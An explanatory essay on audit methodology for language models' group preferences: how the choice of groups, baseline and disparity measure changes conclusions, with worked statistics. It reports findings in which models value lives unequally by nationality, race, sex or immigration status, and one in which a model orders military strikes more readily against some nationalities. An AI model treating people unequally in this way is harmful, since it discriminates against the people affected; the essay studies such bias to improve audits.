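# How the choice of comparison set shapes conclusions in audits of model group preferences

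## What these audits measure and what a comparison set is

An audit of group preferences tests whether a language model favours some groups of people over others, by nationality, race, sex or religion. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) reported that GPT-4o valued human lives unequally by nationality, with one Japanese life worth roughly ten American lives. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested the same model on the same countries but allowed "no preference" as an answer, and GPT-4o gave that answer for every pair.

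The two teams asked different questions and drew opposite conclusions about the same model, though neither miscounted. Both were looking for a group preference, which is a systematic difference in how a model treats or values people when only their group label changes. This definition covers only the model's outputs. The teams also disagree about whether anything inside the model should be called a value.

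### Two designs

In a direct-choice audit, the options are the groups themselves. The auditor asks the model to choose whose lives to save or which country to trust. Mazeika and colleagues used this method. *AI Values Dashboard* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2026), a public site of the Center for AI Safety, asks models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 which of two countries they trust "more to be a force for good in the world". *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, an October 2025 blog post by Arctotherium, applied a similar method to race and sex and found only one model, Grok 4 Fast, that valued the groups roughly equally in both cases.

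In a matched-case audit, the model judges a CV, a loan request or a patient's file, and the auditor changes only the group label, usually by changing the name. The auditor never asks the model about groups. The design comes from labour economics. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with White-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

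Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a version of this experiment with fourteen language models as the employer. They took about 6,000 real US job postings and wrote four pairs of candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. In the other 94% of pairs, both candidates got the same answer. Every model in the study from 2024 or later showed either no reliable gap or a gap in favour of Black-sounding names, the largest being 3.01 points.

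I think the evidence so far gives little reason to treat the two designs as measures of the same trait.

A direct question contains only the group labels, so any answer that isn't neutral is a group preference by construction. But few deployed systems face such questions, and Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, a benchmark of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions, warn that a model can answer questions about groups evenhandedly and still act differently once its answers become decisions. A matched case is much closer to real use, but the label that identifies the group can also convey other information. Morla and colleagues point out that a name signals social class and familiarity along with race, and that no audit by name can fully separate them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test of 14.8 million prompts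 in which different cues for the same group changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped.

### From one question to a choice probability

Mazeika and colleagues showed the model two outcomes, Option A and Option B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told it to reply with a single letter. This is a forced choice, a question that requires the model to pick one option. The format gets an answer where an open question might get a refusal or a statement that all people have equal worth. But it also makes a model with no preference pick an option, and that case is common. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models reply "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their stated preferences, such replies made up between 48.2% and 100% of the answers, depending on the model.

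When a model has no strong preference, the order of the options often determines its answer. An option order effect is a change in the answer caused by an option's position or letter rather than by what the option describes. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) traced the effect to uncertainty between the leading options combined with a bias towards certain positions. This is a problem for audits of group preferences because a model that is nearly indifferent between two nationalities is uncertain in this way. The size of the effect is well established, but *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that researchers still dispute whether the letter or the position contributes more to it.

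The usual remedy is to ask every question in both orders. Suppose an auditor asks a model to choose between saving a life in Japan and a life in Italy, ten times in each order (the numbers are invented):

- With Japan as option A, the model picks Japan 9 times out of 10.
- With Japan as option B, it picks Japan 3 times out of 10.

An auditor who used only the first order would report a 90% preference for Japan. Pooling both orders gives Japan 12 out of 20 answers, a choice probability of 0.6. The model picked "A" in 16 of the 20 answers, or 80%, so its tilt towards "A" is 30 points above an even split, compared with 10 points for Japan. With so few answers, the standard error on the 0.6 is about 0.09, and an even split remains quite possible. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) also draws the label letters at random, so that no item keeps a favoured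 letter.

Repetition is not the only route to a probability. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, who studied investment choices, repeated the question and counted answers for closed models, but for open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, they read off the scores that the model gives to "A" and "B" before it answers. If those scores are u_A and u_B, and the model answers with one of the two letters, then

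P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)/τ))

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. A score gap of 0.4 gives a 60% chance of "A" at temperature 1, a 69% chance at temperature 0.5, and near certainty as the temperature approaches zero. A choice probability therefore means little without the temperature beside it. Gao and colleagues set theirs to zero, which is meant to give the same case the same answer every time, and their percentages come from the variety of cases instead.

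Researchers disagree somewhat about how to interpret order effects. A revised version of *Utility Engineering* (2025) argues that a model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference it isn't allowed to state. GPT-4o chose $10,000 over a car in both orders and the car over $1,000 in both orders, but when offered $3,000 or the car, it answered "A" both times. Averaging over the two orders also made the fitted preferences better at predicting held-out choices. This is decent evidence that a model can have both order effects and real preferences. But averaging hides the difference between a model that always answers "A" and one that picks each country half the time in either order, since both get a pooled score of 0.5. Publishing the results for each order separately would distinguish the two cases and requires no extra data. For its dashboard, the Center for AI Safety asks each question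 once in each order and records a tie when the model's choice changes with the order.

Matched cases have the same problem when the model sees several at once. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models applications for jobs, loans and medical triage, sometimes one at a time and sometimes in sets of four to rank. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on rank was 0.049 standard deviations, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that position matters more. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties throughout, reasoning that a strict order over identical applications is arbitrary except for the influence of position. The models tied every set of four that differed only in the candidate's name. They also tied every set that differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so the ties are poor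 evidence that the models were hiding a racial preference.

### The four parts of a comparison set

Every number so far is relative to something. The comparison set is everything a result is relative to, and it has four parts.

The groups are the ones the auditor lists. Mazeika and colleagues listed eleven countries, Gao and colleagues two races, and Morla and colleagues six combinations of race and sex. The baseline group is the one the auditor compares the other groups' results against. Japan is the baseline for the figure of ten American lives, and White men are the baseline in *AgentFairBench*. The option list is the alternatives the model is given in one question. It may be two countries, four candidates, or "yes" and "no", and it includes "no preference" if the auditor offers it. The pool is all the items that the auditor compares with one another and fits scores from. The dashboard's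 pool is every country on it, and its single ranking uses all the answers, so a country's score depends partly on questions in which it did not appear. An audit that reports only the gap between two callback rates has no pool beyond those two groups.

In a hypothetical matched-case audit of a lending model, the auditor submits the same 1,000 loan requests four times, changing only the applicant's group.

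| Group | Approved, of 1,000 | Gap from P (points) | Gap from R (points) | Gap from the four-group average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 720 | 0 | +22 | +12 |
| Q | 600 | −12 | +10 | 0 |
| R | 500 | −22 | 0 | −10 |
| S | 580 | −14 | +8 | −2 |

A reader who compares Q with P would conclude that the lending model penalises Q, while one who compares Q with R would conclude that it favours Q. Both use the correct figures, and chance doesn't explain either result, since the noise in a gap is only around two points with 1,000 requests per group. A reader who compares Q with the average of the four groups would conclude that Q gets ordinary treatment, but this also depends on which groups the auditor included. Without P, the average would fall to 56% and Q would be four points above it, even though the decisions about Q applicants would be the same.

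### Differing between groups, and bias against one of them

Readers of that table would still agree that the model does not treat the four groups alike. An auditor does not need a baseline group to check whether a model treats groups differently. The auditor can measure the spread from the highest group to the lowest, or shuffle the group labels among the matched cases many times and check whether the differences between groups are unusually large under the real labels.

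The spread across groups has to be compared with a fair measure of noise, which is easy to get wrong. Morla and colleagues first compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two repeat runs of the same case, found a ratio of about 2.4, and read it as a substantial disparity. They then proved that, under normally distributed noise, the ratio averages about 2.25 even when the label has no effect, because the highest and lowest of six results tend to be further apart than two results are. After they corrected for this, two combinations of model and task still showed a wide spread, but no consistent order among the groups. In four hiring combinations, the spread was unremarkable, but the shuffling test found a small, consistent effect, with White male names scoring lowest.

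Whether a model is biased against a named group is a different question, and it always needs a baseline. The formula that Morla and colleagues use makes the dependence plain:

Δ = E[δ(a_g, a_g0)]

Here a_g is the model's decision on a case with label g, a_g0 is its decision on the same case with the baseline label, δ is a measure of how far apart the two decisions are, and E is the average over cases. The calculation requires a baseline g0. The team chose White men "only as a reporting convenience" and had their software compute every other pairing as well. People probably confuse the two questions because they are nearly the same when there are only two groups. In the study by Gao and colleagues, a nonzero White-minus-Black gap shows that the model treats the groups differently, and its sign shows which group the model disfavours relative to the other. With a third group, a single gap is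 no longer enough to answer both questions.

The baseline can also be reality or an ideal instead of another group. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, distinguish bias as a gap between the model's picture and reality from bias as a gap between that picture and an ideal, normally equal treatment. Equality is the natural ideal for job applicants with identical CVs, but it is a less obvious choice for states, which do behave differently. Choi and colleagues asked four models which of two permanent members of the UN Security Council was more "uncooperative", for every pair and in both orders, and compared the resulting ranking with one built from the countries' actual votes. Under the ideal of equality, any country that the models single out more often than the others is a victim of bias, whereas under the voting baseline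 only the excess over the country's voting record counts as bias.

Across this and four other tests, the models placed China and Russia further towards the opposing side than the baselines did, and Britain, France and the United States further towards the supportive side. How strong this evidence is depends on the baselines. The researchers call their baseline for the cooperation question a "pseudo" unbiased status, which is reasonable because an analyst who thinks that voting against a bad resolution is a form of cooperation would build a different ranking from the same votes and find a different bias in the same answers.

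## Choosing which groups to compare

Choi and colleagues had little choice about which countries to compare, because their claim was about the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most claims are vaguer. "GPT-4o is biased against Americans" could mean that the model values Americans less than people from most of the world, less than people from other rich countries, or less than Chinese people. An auditor would need a broad sample of countries to test the first claim, but only the US and China to test the last.

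Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave four models neutral accounts of 109 historical events, each with the views of two countries from among the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China. They asked which view was correct, and the model could also answer that both were right or both wrong. GPT-4o-mini chose the American view in 81% of its answers on disputes with China, and in 76% on disputes with Britain and with the Soviet Union. This is fair evidence about how the model ranks the accounts of these four powers, although the 81% rests on only 14 events, each put to the model three times. It is weak evidence about national perspectives in general, and the researchers acknowledge that they left out the Global South. Their data present the Korean War as a dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union, with no Korean view for the model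 to choose.

### The reference class problem

Suppose a lending model approves 58% of women, 54% of Black applicants, 61% of Nigerian citizens and 47% of Black women. A Black woman with Nigerian citizenship applies. Each rate is precise and correct, but she belongs to all four groups, so it is unclear which one gives her chance of approval. This is the reference class problem, which philosophers of probability have discussed since the nineteenth century. It arises because one person belongs to many classes and the rate differs by class.

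In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argued that the reference class problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that don't define probability as a frequency. He proposed treating conditional probabilities as the basic kind. On this view, the applicant has no single chance of approval, but one chance given that she is a woman, another given that she is a Black woman, and so on. This leaves the practical question of which of these chances to act on.

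An auditor should therefore name the reference class when stating a result. "The model approves 47% of Black women" does this, but "the model disadvantages applicants like her" doesn't specify which applicants count as like her. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once but can't solve it for an individual case, so they offer little help to an auditor with one claim about one group. More data would make each of the four rates more precise, but which rate matters depends only on the claim.

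### Merging and splitting groups

Suppose another lending model approves 56% of applicants from group A, 52% from group B and 36% from group C, and the groups are the same size. An auditor who combines the three gets an approval rate of (56 + 52 + 36)/3 = 48%. If the model also approves 48% of applicants from group D, comparing D with the combined group shows no disparity, even though C's approval rate is 12 points lower than D's and 20 points lower than A's.

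The merged rate also depends on each group's share. If C makes up only a tenth of the merged group, and A and B share the rest equally, the merged rate rises to 52.2%. The merged group now seems to have a four-point advantage over D, even though it includes the applicants the model treats worst. In a matched-case audit, the auditor sets these shares, often without thinking about it, by deciding how many names to take from each community.

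Many everyday categories merge groups in this way. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, examined "Asian Pacific Islander", which covers Japanese, Asian Indian, Cambodian and Hmong people, among others. The category dates from an effort in the late 1960s to unite disparate groups, so there is little reason to expect a model to treat its members alike. IBM's fairness toolkit, AI Fairness 360, merges even more groups, reducing race to White and Non-White for the many algorithms that can handle only two groups. Wang and colleagues found that the best level of detail for training varied by algorithm, but for evaluation they recommend using as many groups as are known.

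*The Lifeboat Test* (2026), an experiment by the machine-run website The Stochastic Parrot, had 22 models choose which of twelve lifeboats to save. When the rules barred choosing at random or by position, the models saved Black Africans 14.5 percentage points more often than chance would, and White Africans 14.5 points less often. The average of the two groups is exactly the chance rate. Nearly a third of the replies named no usable set of boats, so the figures are weak evidence of bias, but they show how averaging two groups can hide a large difference between them.

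The models probably would not have saved a boat labelled simply "Africans" at the rate of chance, because the word would mostly suggest Black Africans. An auditor who merges labels in the question creates a new label and needs a new run to see how the model responds to it, because averaging the results for the separate labels can't show this. This makes merging riskier in direct-choice audits than in matched-case ones.

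Splitting groups can also reveal that the list of groups is too narrow for the claim. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, put models in charge of a fictional country that could save 1,000 of its civilians only with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. In 32 runs per nationality, Claude Sonnet 5.5 never ordered the strike when the enemy civilians were American, but ordered it 3 times when they were Israeli, 13 when French, 26 when Russian, and 27 each when Chinese or Iranian. Merging the first three nationalities into one bloc and the last three into another gives strike rates of 17% and 83%, which looks like a simple preference for the West. The separate figures show that the model protected the French much less than Americans.

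The cause is also unclear, because every real country on the list is either an ally or an adversary of the United States. Adding Japan, an ally outside the West, and India, a democracy outside the alliance, would help separate the explanations. Fitoussi found the pattern in a weaker form in Haiku 5.5 and not at all in Opus 5.5, so it is not general even among Claude models.

### Labels and intersections

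Researchers on algorithmic fairness often adopt racial categories with little attention to where they came from or whether they suit the purpose, according to *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019). As KFF's *Understanding Racial and Ethnic Identity in Federal Data* explains, a 2024 update to the US federal standards combined the questions on race and Hispanic ethnicity and added a category for Middle Eastern or North African people, for a total of seven categories. The older standards counted these people as White, so an auditor who copied the official list in 2023 would have merged Arab Americans with White Americans by default.

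An audit that compares the right races and the right sexes can still miss disparities between combinations of the two. Suppose a model approves 60% of Black men and 60% of White women, but 40% of Black women and 40% of White men. If the four groups are the same size, the approval rate is 50% for each race and each sex. An auditor who checks race and sex separately finds no disparity, even though men and women of the same race differ by 20 points, as do Black and White people of the same sex. Wang and colleagues give this as the main reason to examine intersections, or groups defined by more than one attribute.

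*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) tested a model trained on medical notes and reported a pattern for Black women (p = 0.050) but not for Black men (p = 0.340), which it describes as invisible to an analysis by race alone. This is weak evidence that the two groups differ, because both effects had the same sign, and one result can be borderline significant and the other well short of it even when the underlying effects are the same. The direct approach is to test the difference between Black women and Black men.

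Testing a claim sometimes requires crossing the group with a variable that isn't another group. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) crossed the victim's sex with the type of violence (abuse or torture). A general tendency to protect women should appear equally for both types, while a tendency that comes from public debate about violence against women should appear mainly for abuse.

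The number of intersectional groups grows quickly as attributes are added. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Its main concern is that real datasets contain too few people in most of these groups. Auditors of language models can write as many cases as they like, so their problem is mostly the cost of running them. Testing each group with 400 prompts would take over a million prompts.

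Himmelreich and colleagues propose testing each group against a minimum standard instead of testing for equality, and they show how much the burden of proof matters. Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy and a group has 50 cases. Their "optimist" presumes that the model is fair and rejects this only if the group's accuracy plus 1.64 standard errors is below 70%, so a group with 60% accuracy would pass. Their "pessimist" presumes that the model is unfair and requires the accuracy minus 1.64 standard errors to exceed 70%, so a group with 79% accuracy would fail. For a group of this size, the result therefore depends on the starting presumption whenever accuracy is between about 60% and 79%.

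### Why longer lists show larger gaps

Chance alone produces a gap between the highest and lowest group, and this gap grows as more groups are compared. Morla and colleagues first mistook it for a disparity. The table gives its size for a model that treats all groups alike, assuming independent, normally distributed estimates with the same standard error. The last two columns convert the gaps into percentage points for groups with a true rate of 50% and 400 answers each, which gives a standard error of 2.5 points.

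| Groups | Expected gap (standard errors) | Gap that chance exceeds 5% of the time (standard errors) | Expected gap (points) | 5% threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 2.77 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 3.86 | 5.8 | 9.6 |
| 11 | 3.17 | 4.55 | 7.9 | 11.4 |
| 20 | 3.74 | 5.01 | 9.3 | 12.5 |

A nine-point gap between two groups would be good evidence of a group preference, but an impartial model would produce about the same gap between the highest and lowest of twenty countries. Adding groups widens the expected gap even more when the total number of answers is fixed, because each group then gets fewer answers and its estimate becomes noisier. For an impartial model, the expected gap rises from 1.2 points to 7.9 when an auditor spreads 4,400 answers over eleven groups instead of two.

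The problem isn't limited to the gap between highest and lowest. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people in anywhere from 5 to 150 equal groups and tested six summaries of disparity, including ratios and average deviations. All six overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. For the variance they derived the size of the error exactly:

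E[observed variance] = true variance + average of σ_k²

where σ_k is the standard error for group k. The correction is to subtract the average squared standard error from the observed variance. If eleven countries have observed rates with a standard deviation of 3 points and a standard error of 2.5, the corrected variance is 9 − 6.25 = 2.75, and the standard deviation falls to about 1.7 points.

Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, adds its own noise, which needs a further correction. In a simulation with 100 equal-sized groups and no true differences, the usual 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never included the true value of zero, while the doubly corrected ones included it 99.7% of the time. On real census data, where some groups were tiny, Lum and colleagues found that a disparity by race and age in a classifier's true positive rate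 was no longer significant after the correction.

The table is only a rough guide for a matched-case audit, because the same cases appear under every label and so the estimates aren't independent. Shuffling the labels within each case is a better test. If 30 of 10,000 shuffles produce a gap between the highest and lowest groups at least as large as the real one, the p-value is about 0.003.

*Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) reports a two-group version of this test, which randomly swaps the male and female results for each decision. All seven models leaned slightly towards the female side, with shares from 51.8% to 54.6%, and every lean remained significant after a correction for testing several models.

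Two further checks take little effort. Auditors can send the same case twice with the same label to measure how often answers change on a rerun anyway. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* reports that clinical audits rarely compare this rate with the share of answers that change with the label. Auditors can also plant a disparity of known size in the data and see whether the test recovers it. None of Vohra and Ravikiran's 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, and this null result is more convincing because they had tested their method on a planted disparity.

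The length of the list also limits how high results expressed as multiples of chance can go. In *Silenced Biases* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to pick one of ten groups in answer to questions such as who is most likely to be a terrorist. An impartial model would pick each group 10% of the time, but in the worst cases this one picked a group eight or nine times as often. With only two groups, chance is 50%, so even a model that always picked the same group would reach only twice chance.

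### From nationality to race, sex and immigration status

In the nationality audit by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o valued Nigerians most, followed by Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans. It valued one Nigerian life at roughly twenty American ones. The bottom five countries are all rich, Western and mostly White, so the list can hardly show which of these traits the model was responding to. The list also included only one African and one Latin American country, which is weak evidence for any claim about either region.

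Arctotherium (2025) applied the same method to newer models and different categories. The method fits a statistical model to thousands of forced choices and derives exchange rates, which are the number of lives in one group that count as equal to one life in another. The October 2025 post covered race, sex, immigration status and religion, and a follow-up in November added political affiliation. The models in the October post were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and its Mini and Nano versions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2, Kimi K2 and Grok 4 Fast. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

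| List | Model | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 Black life = 8 White lives; 1 South Asian life = 18 White lives |
| Race | GPT-5 | 1 life of any other race = about 20 White lives |
| Sex | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 woman = about 1.5 men |
| Sex | GPT-5 Mini | 1 woman = 4.35 men |
| Immigration | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 undocumented immigrant = over 40 native-born Americans |
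| Immigration | DeepSeek V3.1 | 1 native-born American = 4.33 skilled immigrants |

Unlike the nationality list, the race list mentioned no countries, yet the word "white" still lowered the value of a life, so national wealth is unlikely to be the whole explanation, at least for these models. For some models, it also mattered how finely the list divided race. GPT-5 valued all the other races almost equally, so an auditor could have merged them into "non-White" and lost very little information. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same merger would have hidden a ratio of 2.25 between the values of South Asian and Black lives. Arctotherium's list for sex included non-binary people, whom most of the models preferred to both women and men. An auditor who listed only men and women would have found a preference for women but missed the stronger preference for non-binary people.

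The immigration list is the weakest, and it produced the most extreme number. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued an undocumented immigrant at about 7,000 ICE agents, the officers who enforce US immigration law. But the list mixes immigration statuses with an occupation, ICE agent. Haiku also ranked "undocumented immigrants" first and "illegal aliens" second from last, although, as readers of the post pointed out, both terms refer to the same people. That difference can't be a preference between groups of people. The model was probably responding, at least in part, to the tone of the words, and the same may be true of "white". One reader predicted that "American with German ancestry" would do much better than "White", which an auditor could easily test.

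Other objections concern the method more than the lists. Mazeika wrote in an online discussion that letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, so the published ratios may describe only answers given without reasoning. GPT-4o expressed no preference between nationalities when Khan and colleagues gave it that option. These are good reasons to doubt that a ratio of 20 to 1 would carry over to a real decision, but they don't explain why the forced choices lean the same way in so many models from different companies.

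Arctotherium believed that xAI had deliberately made Grok 4 Fast an exception, because the roughly equal values it placed on different groups matched Elon Musk's views. He asked the company to publish its method. This explanation is a guess, and a model that ignores the tone of a label would give the same result. Comparing several names for the same group would help distinguish the two explanations, since a model trained only to treat races and sexes equally might still value "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens" differently.

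### Drawing up the list

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by fixing the list in four steps before collecting any data.

1. Write the claim in one sentence that names the groups and the treatment. "The model saves White people less often than people of other races" dictates a list, while "the model is racially biased" does not.

2. Take the candidate groups from a list that someone else drew up for another purpose, such as the UN's member states, the seven US federal categories or the characteristics that equality law protects. If the list is too long, draw from it at random within regions. Four countries from each of five regions make twenty, and the auditor then knows from the start that chance alone will produce a gap of about 3.7 standard errors.

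3. Give a reason for each exclusion, along with the claims that it rules out. Cost is an acceptable reason for leaving out most of Africa, but the auditor then can't report a finding about Africans.

4. Run both a coarse and a fine version. In a matched-case audit this only requires recording the detailed label for every case and merging afterwards. In a direct-choice audit the model has to see both sets of labels, "Asian" as well as "Japanese" and "Hmong", in separate runs. If the coarse version shows no disparity and the fine version shows one larger than chance would produce, the auditor should report the fine result and name the groups that the average concealed. If only the coarse version shows a disparity, the fine groups may simply have too few answers each, and the auditor needs more data before calling them equal.

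## Choosing the baseline group and the measure of disparity

An auditor who has fixed the list of groups still has to decide what to compare each group with. If r_g is the rate at which the model selects members of group g, and r_b is the baseline's rate, the two usual measures are

gap = r_g − r_b

disparity ratio = r_g / r_b

Changing the baseline group adds the same amount to every gap and multiplies every ratio by the same factor, so it never changes the order of the groups. But it can change which groups fall below a threshold, and therefore whether the model passes the audit. The choice of pivot, the good whose value is fixed at 1, causes a similar problem for exchange rates.

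### One set of decisions, several baselines

A hypothetical screening model selects 60 of 100 applicants from group W, 300 of 600 from X, 96 of 200 from Y and 40 of 100 from Z. Overall, it selects 496 of the 1,000 applicants, or 49.6%. Each of the last four columns gives the groups' disparity ratios against a different baseline.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Against W (best-treated) | Against X (largest) | Against the overall rate | Against Z (lowest rate) |
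|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 100 | 60% | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1.50 |
| X | 600 | 50% | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Y | 200 | 48% | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| Z | 100 | 40% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a US test for hiring procedures, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. Z fails the test against W but passes it against X and against the overall rate. Z would have failed all three comparisons if the model had selected one fewer applicant from Z. The overall rate includes Z's applicants, which brings it closer to Z's rate. The model selected 456 of the other 900 applicants, or 50.7%, and Z fails against that rate with a ratio of 0.79.

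*Aequitas*, an open-source audit toolkit (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), let users set the baseline to the largest group, a historically favoured group or the group with the lowest value of the metric. The last option makes sense when the metric measures a harm, such as false accusation, because the group with the lowest value is then the best treated. For a benefit such as selection, that group is the worst treated. The toolkit could also apply the four-fifths rule in both directions, accepting any ratio from 0.8 to 1.25. Under this rule, all four groups in the table pass if X is the baseline. If W is the baseline, only Z fails, and the auditor would report a bias against Z. If Z is the baseline, only W fails, and the auditor would report favouritism towards W.

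### The case for each baseline

The best-treated group is the strictest baseline for a benefit, and choosing it requires no judgement about history. But the auditor identifies it from the results, so its high rate is partly luck. If an impartial model gives every applicant a 50% chance of selection, and there are seven groups of 100, the highest observed rate will average about 57% and the lowest about 43%. The ratio between them is around 0.76, so the model would usually fail a four-fifths test. With 400 applicants per group, the typical ratio is about 0.87.

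The largest group usually has the most precisely estimated rate, and in a company's own records it represents the typical applicant. But if the model treats that group badly, every other group will look fine by comparison. Using the largest group as the baseline also means little in a matched-case audit, because the auditor decides how many cases each group gets.

A historically favoured group is a suitable baseline for an audit of whether old discrimination has carried over into a model. The auditor can name the group before collecting any data, so chance variation in the results doesn't determine the baseline. But a model may not follow the historical pattern. Gao and colleagues found that several newer models slightly preferred Black-sounding names, and an auditor who used White candidates as the baseline and looked only for ratios below 0.80 would miss such a preference. This baseline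 is also hard to apply when no group is obviously the favoured one, as in a list of eleven countries.

Using the average as the baseline treats no group as the standard. This makes it attractive for long lists of countries, but the average changes with the list. For a claim about one group, the average of the other groups is a better baseline than the average of all groups, and Z's two results show why.

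Exact equality requires no baseline group. It is a demanding standard for matched cases and often the right one, but it is less suitable for real applicants because their qualifications may differ between groups.

Human answers to the same questions show whether a model would do better or worse than the people it might replace. In the résumé experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a ratio of 0.67. A model with a ratio of 0.90 would improve on those employers but still be unequal. For direct questions, the auditor also has to decide which humans to ask. A sample of Americans might well favour American lives, and an impartial model would look biased against Americans by comparison.

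### Ratios, differences and the choice of outcome

A gap of four percentage points can look very small or very large, depending on how the auditor expresses it. The table shows the same gap at three acceptance levels.

| Accepted: baseline, group | Gap (points) | Ratio of acceptances | Ratio of rejections | Odds ratio for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98%, 94% | −4 | 0.96 | 3.00 | 0.32 |
| 50%, 46% | −4 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
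| 6%, 2% | −4 | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 |

In the first row, an auditor who compares acceptance rates gets a ratio of 0.96 and would easily pass the model. An auditor who compares rejection rates for the same decisions finds that the model rejects the group three times as often as the baseline. The rejection ratio is more informative for a service that nearly everyone gets, such as a basic bank account, because rejections are the event that matters. For a job that few applicants get, the acceptance ratio is more informative.

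The gap is useful because it converts directly into a number of people. In every row, four points means 400 fewer acceptances among 10,000 applicants from the group. But the gap doesn't show the proportional change in a group's chances, and four points matter more to applicants whose chance was 6% than to those whose chance was 50%.

The choice of measure also affects how the hiring experiments compare. Bertrand and Mullainathan's famous 50% difference in employers' callbacks was a gap of 3.2 percentage points. The largest gap that Gao and colleagues found in a newer model was almost the same size, at 3.01 points, though in the opposite direction. Whether it was as large in relative terms depends on how often the model accepted candidates. If it accepted about 60% of them, a three-point gap would mean a ratio of 0.95 between the groups' acceptance rates.

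A third way to report the result of the same experiment is to count only the pairs in which the name changed the answer. In 1,396 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only one of the two candidates, and in 68% of these pairs it chose the White-named one. This strong lean is compatible with an overall gap of 2.12 points because the model rarely treated the two candidates differently. An auditor who quoted only the 68% would mislead readers about how often names mattered.

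The odds ratio avoids the choice between acceptances and rejections. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 98% gives odds of 49 and one of 94% gives odds of about 15.7. The odds ratio is 0.32 for acceptances and its inverse, 3.13, for rejections. This symmetry makes odds ratios convenient for statistical models, but they are easy to misread. A fall from 50% to 40% gives an odds ratio of 0.67, which many readers would take to mean that the group's chances had fallen by a third, when they had fallen by a fifth.

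An auditor should also check the rate's denominator. Saleiro and colleagues distinguished between the share of a group that a model selects and the group's share of everyone selected. For Z, these are 40% and 8.1%. Dividing Z's share of everyone selected by X's gives 0.13, mostly because X has six times as many applicants, so this ratio is a poor measure of how the model treats individuals.

When the auditor knows the correct decisions, they can compare groups' error rates instead of their selection rates. Saleiro and colleagues recommended focusing on false positives when an intervention could hurt people, and on false negatives when it mainly helps them. A model that flags tenants for fraud investigations could flag two groups equally often but flag far more innocent people in one of them.

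### Why a small baseline group makes every comparison noisy

Every gap includes the baseline's sampling error as well as the group's own. For independent groups,

standard error of the gap = √(r_g(1 − r_g)/n_g + r_b(1 − r_b)/n_b)

where n_g and n_b are the numbers of applicants. W's rate of 60% rests on 100 people and has a standard error of 4.9 points. X's rate has one of only 2.0 points, but the gap between X and W has one of 5.3. Adding more applicants from X could never bring that below 4.9.

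An error in the baseline group's rate also affects every comparison with that group. If W's true rate is 55% but chance raises it to 60% in the sample, X, Y and Z will each look five points worse relative to W than they should. A reader might treat the three shortfalls as independent pieces of evidence, even though the same error inflates all of them.

Ratios have the same problem. Z's ratio against W is 0.67, which clearly fails the four-fifths test, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.89, so the true ratio could pass. Against X, the interval runs from 0.62 to 1.03.

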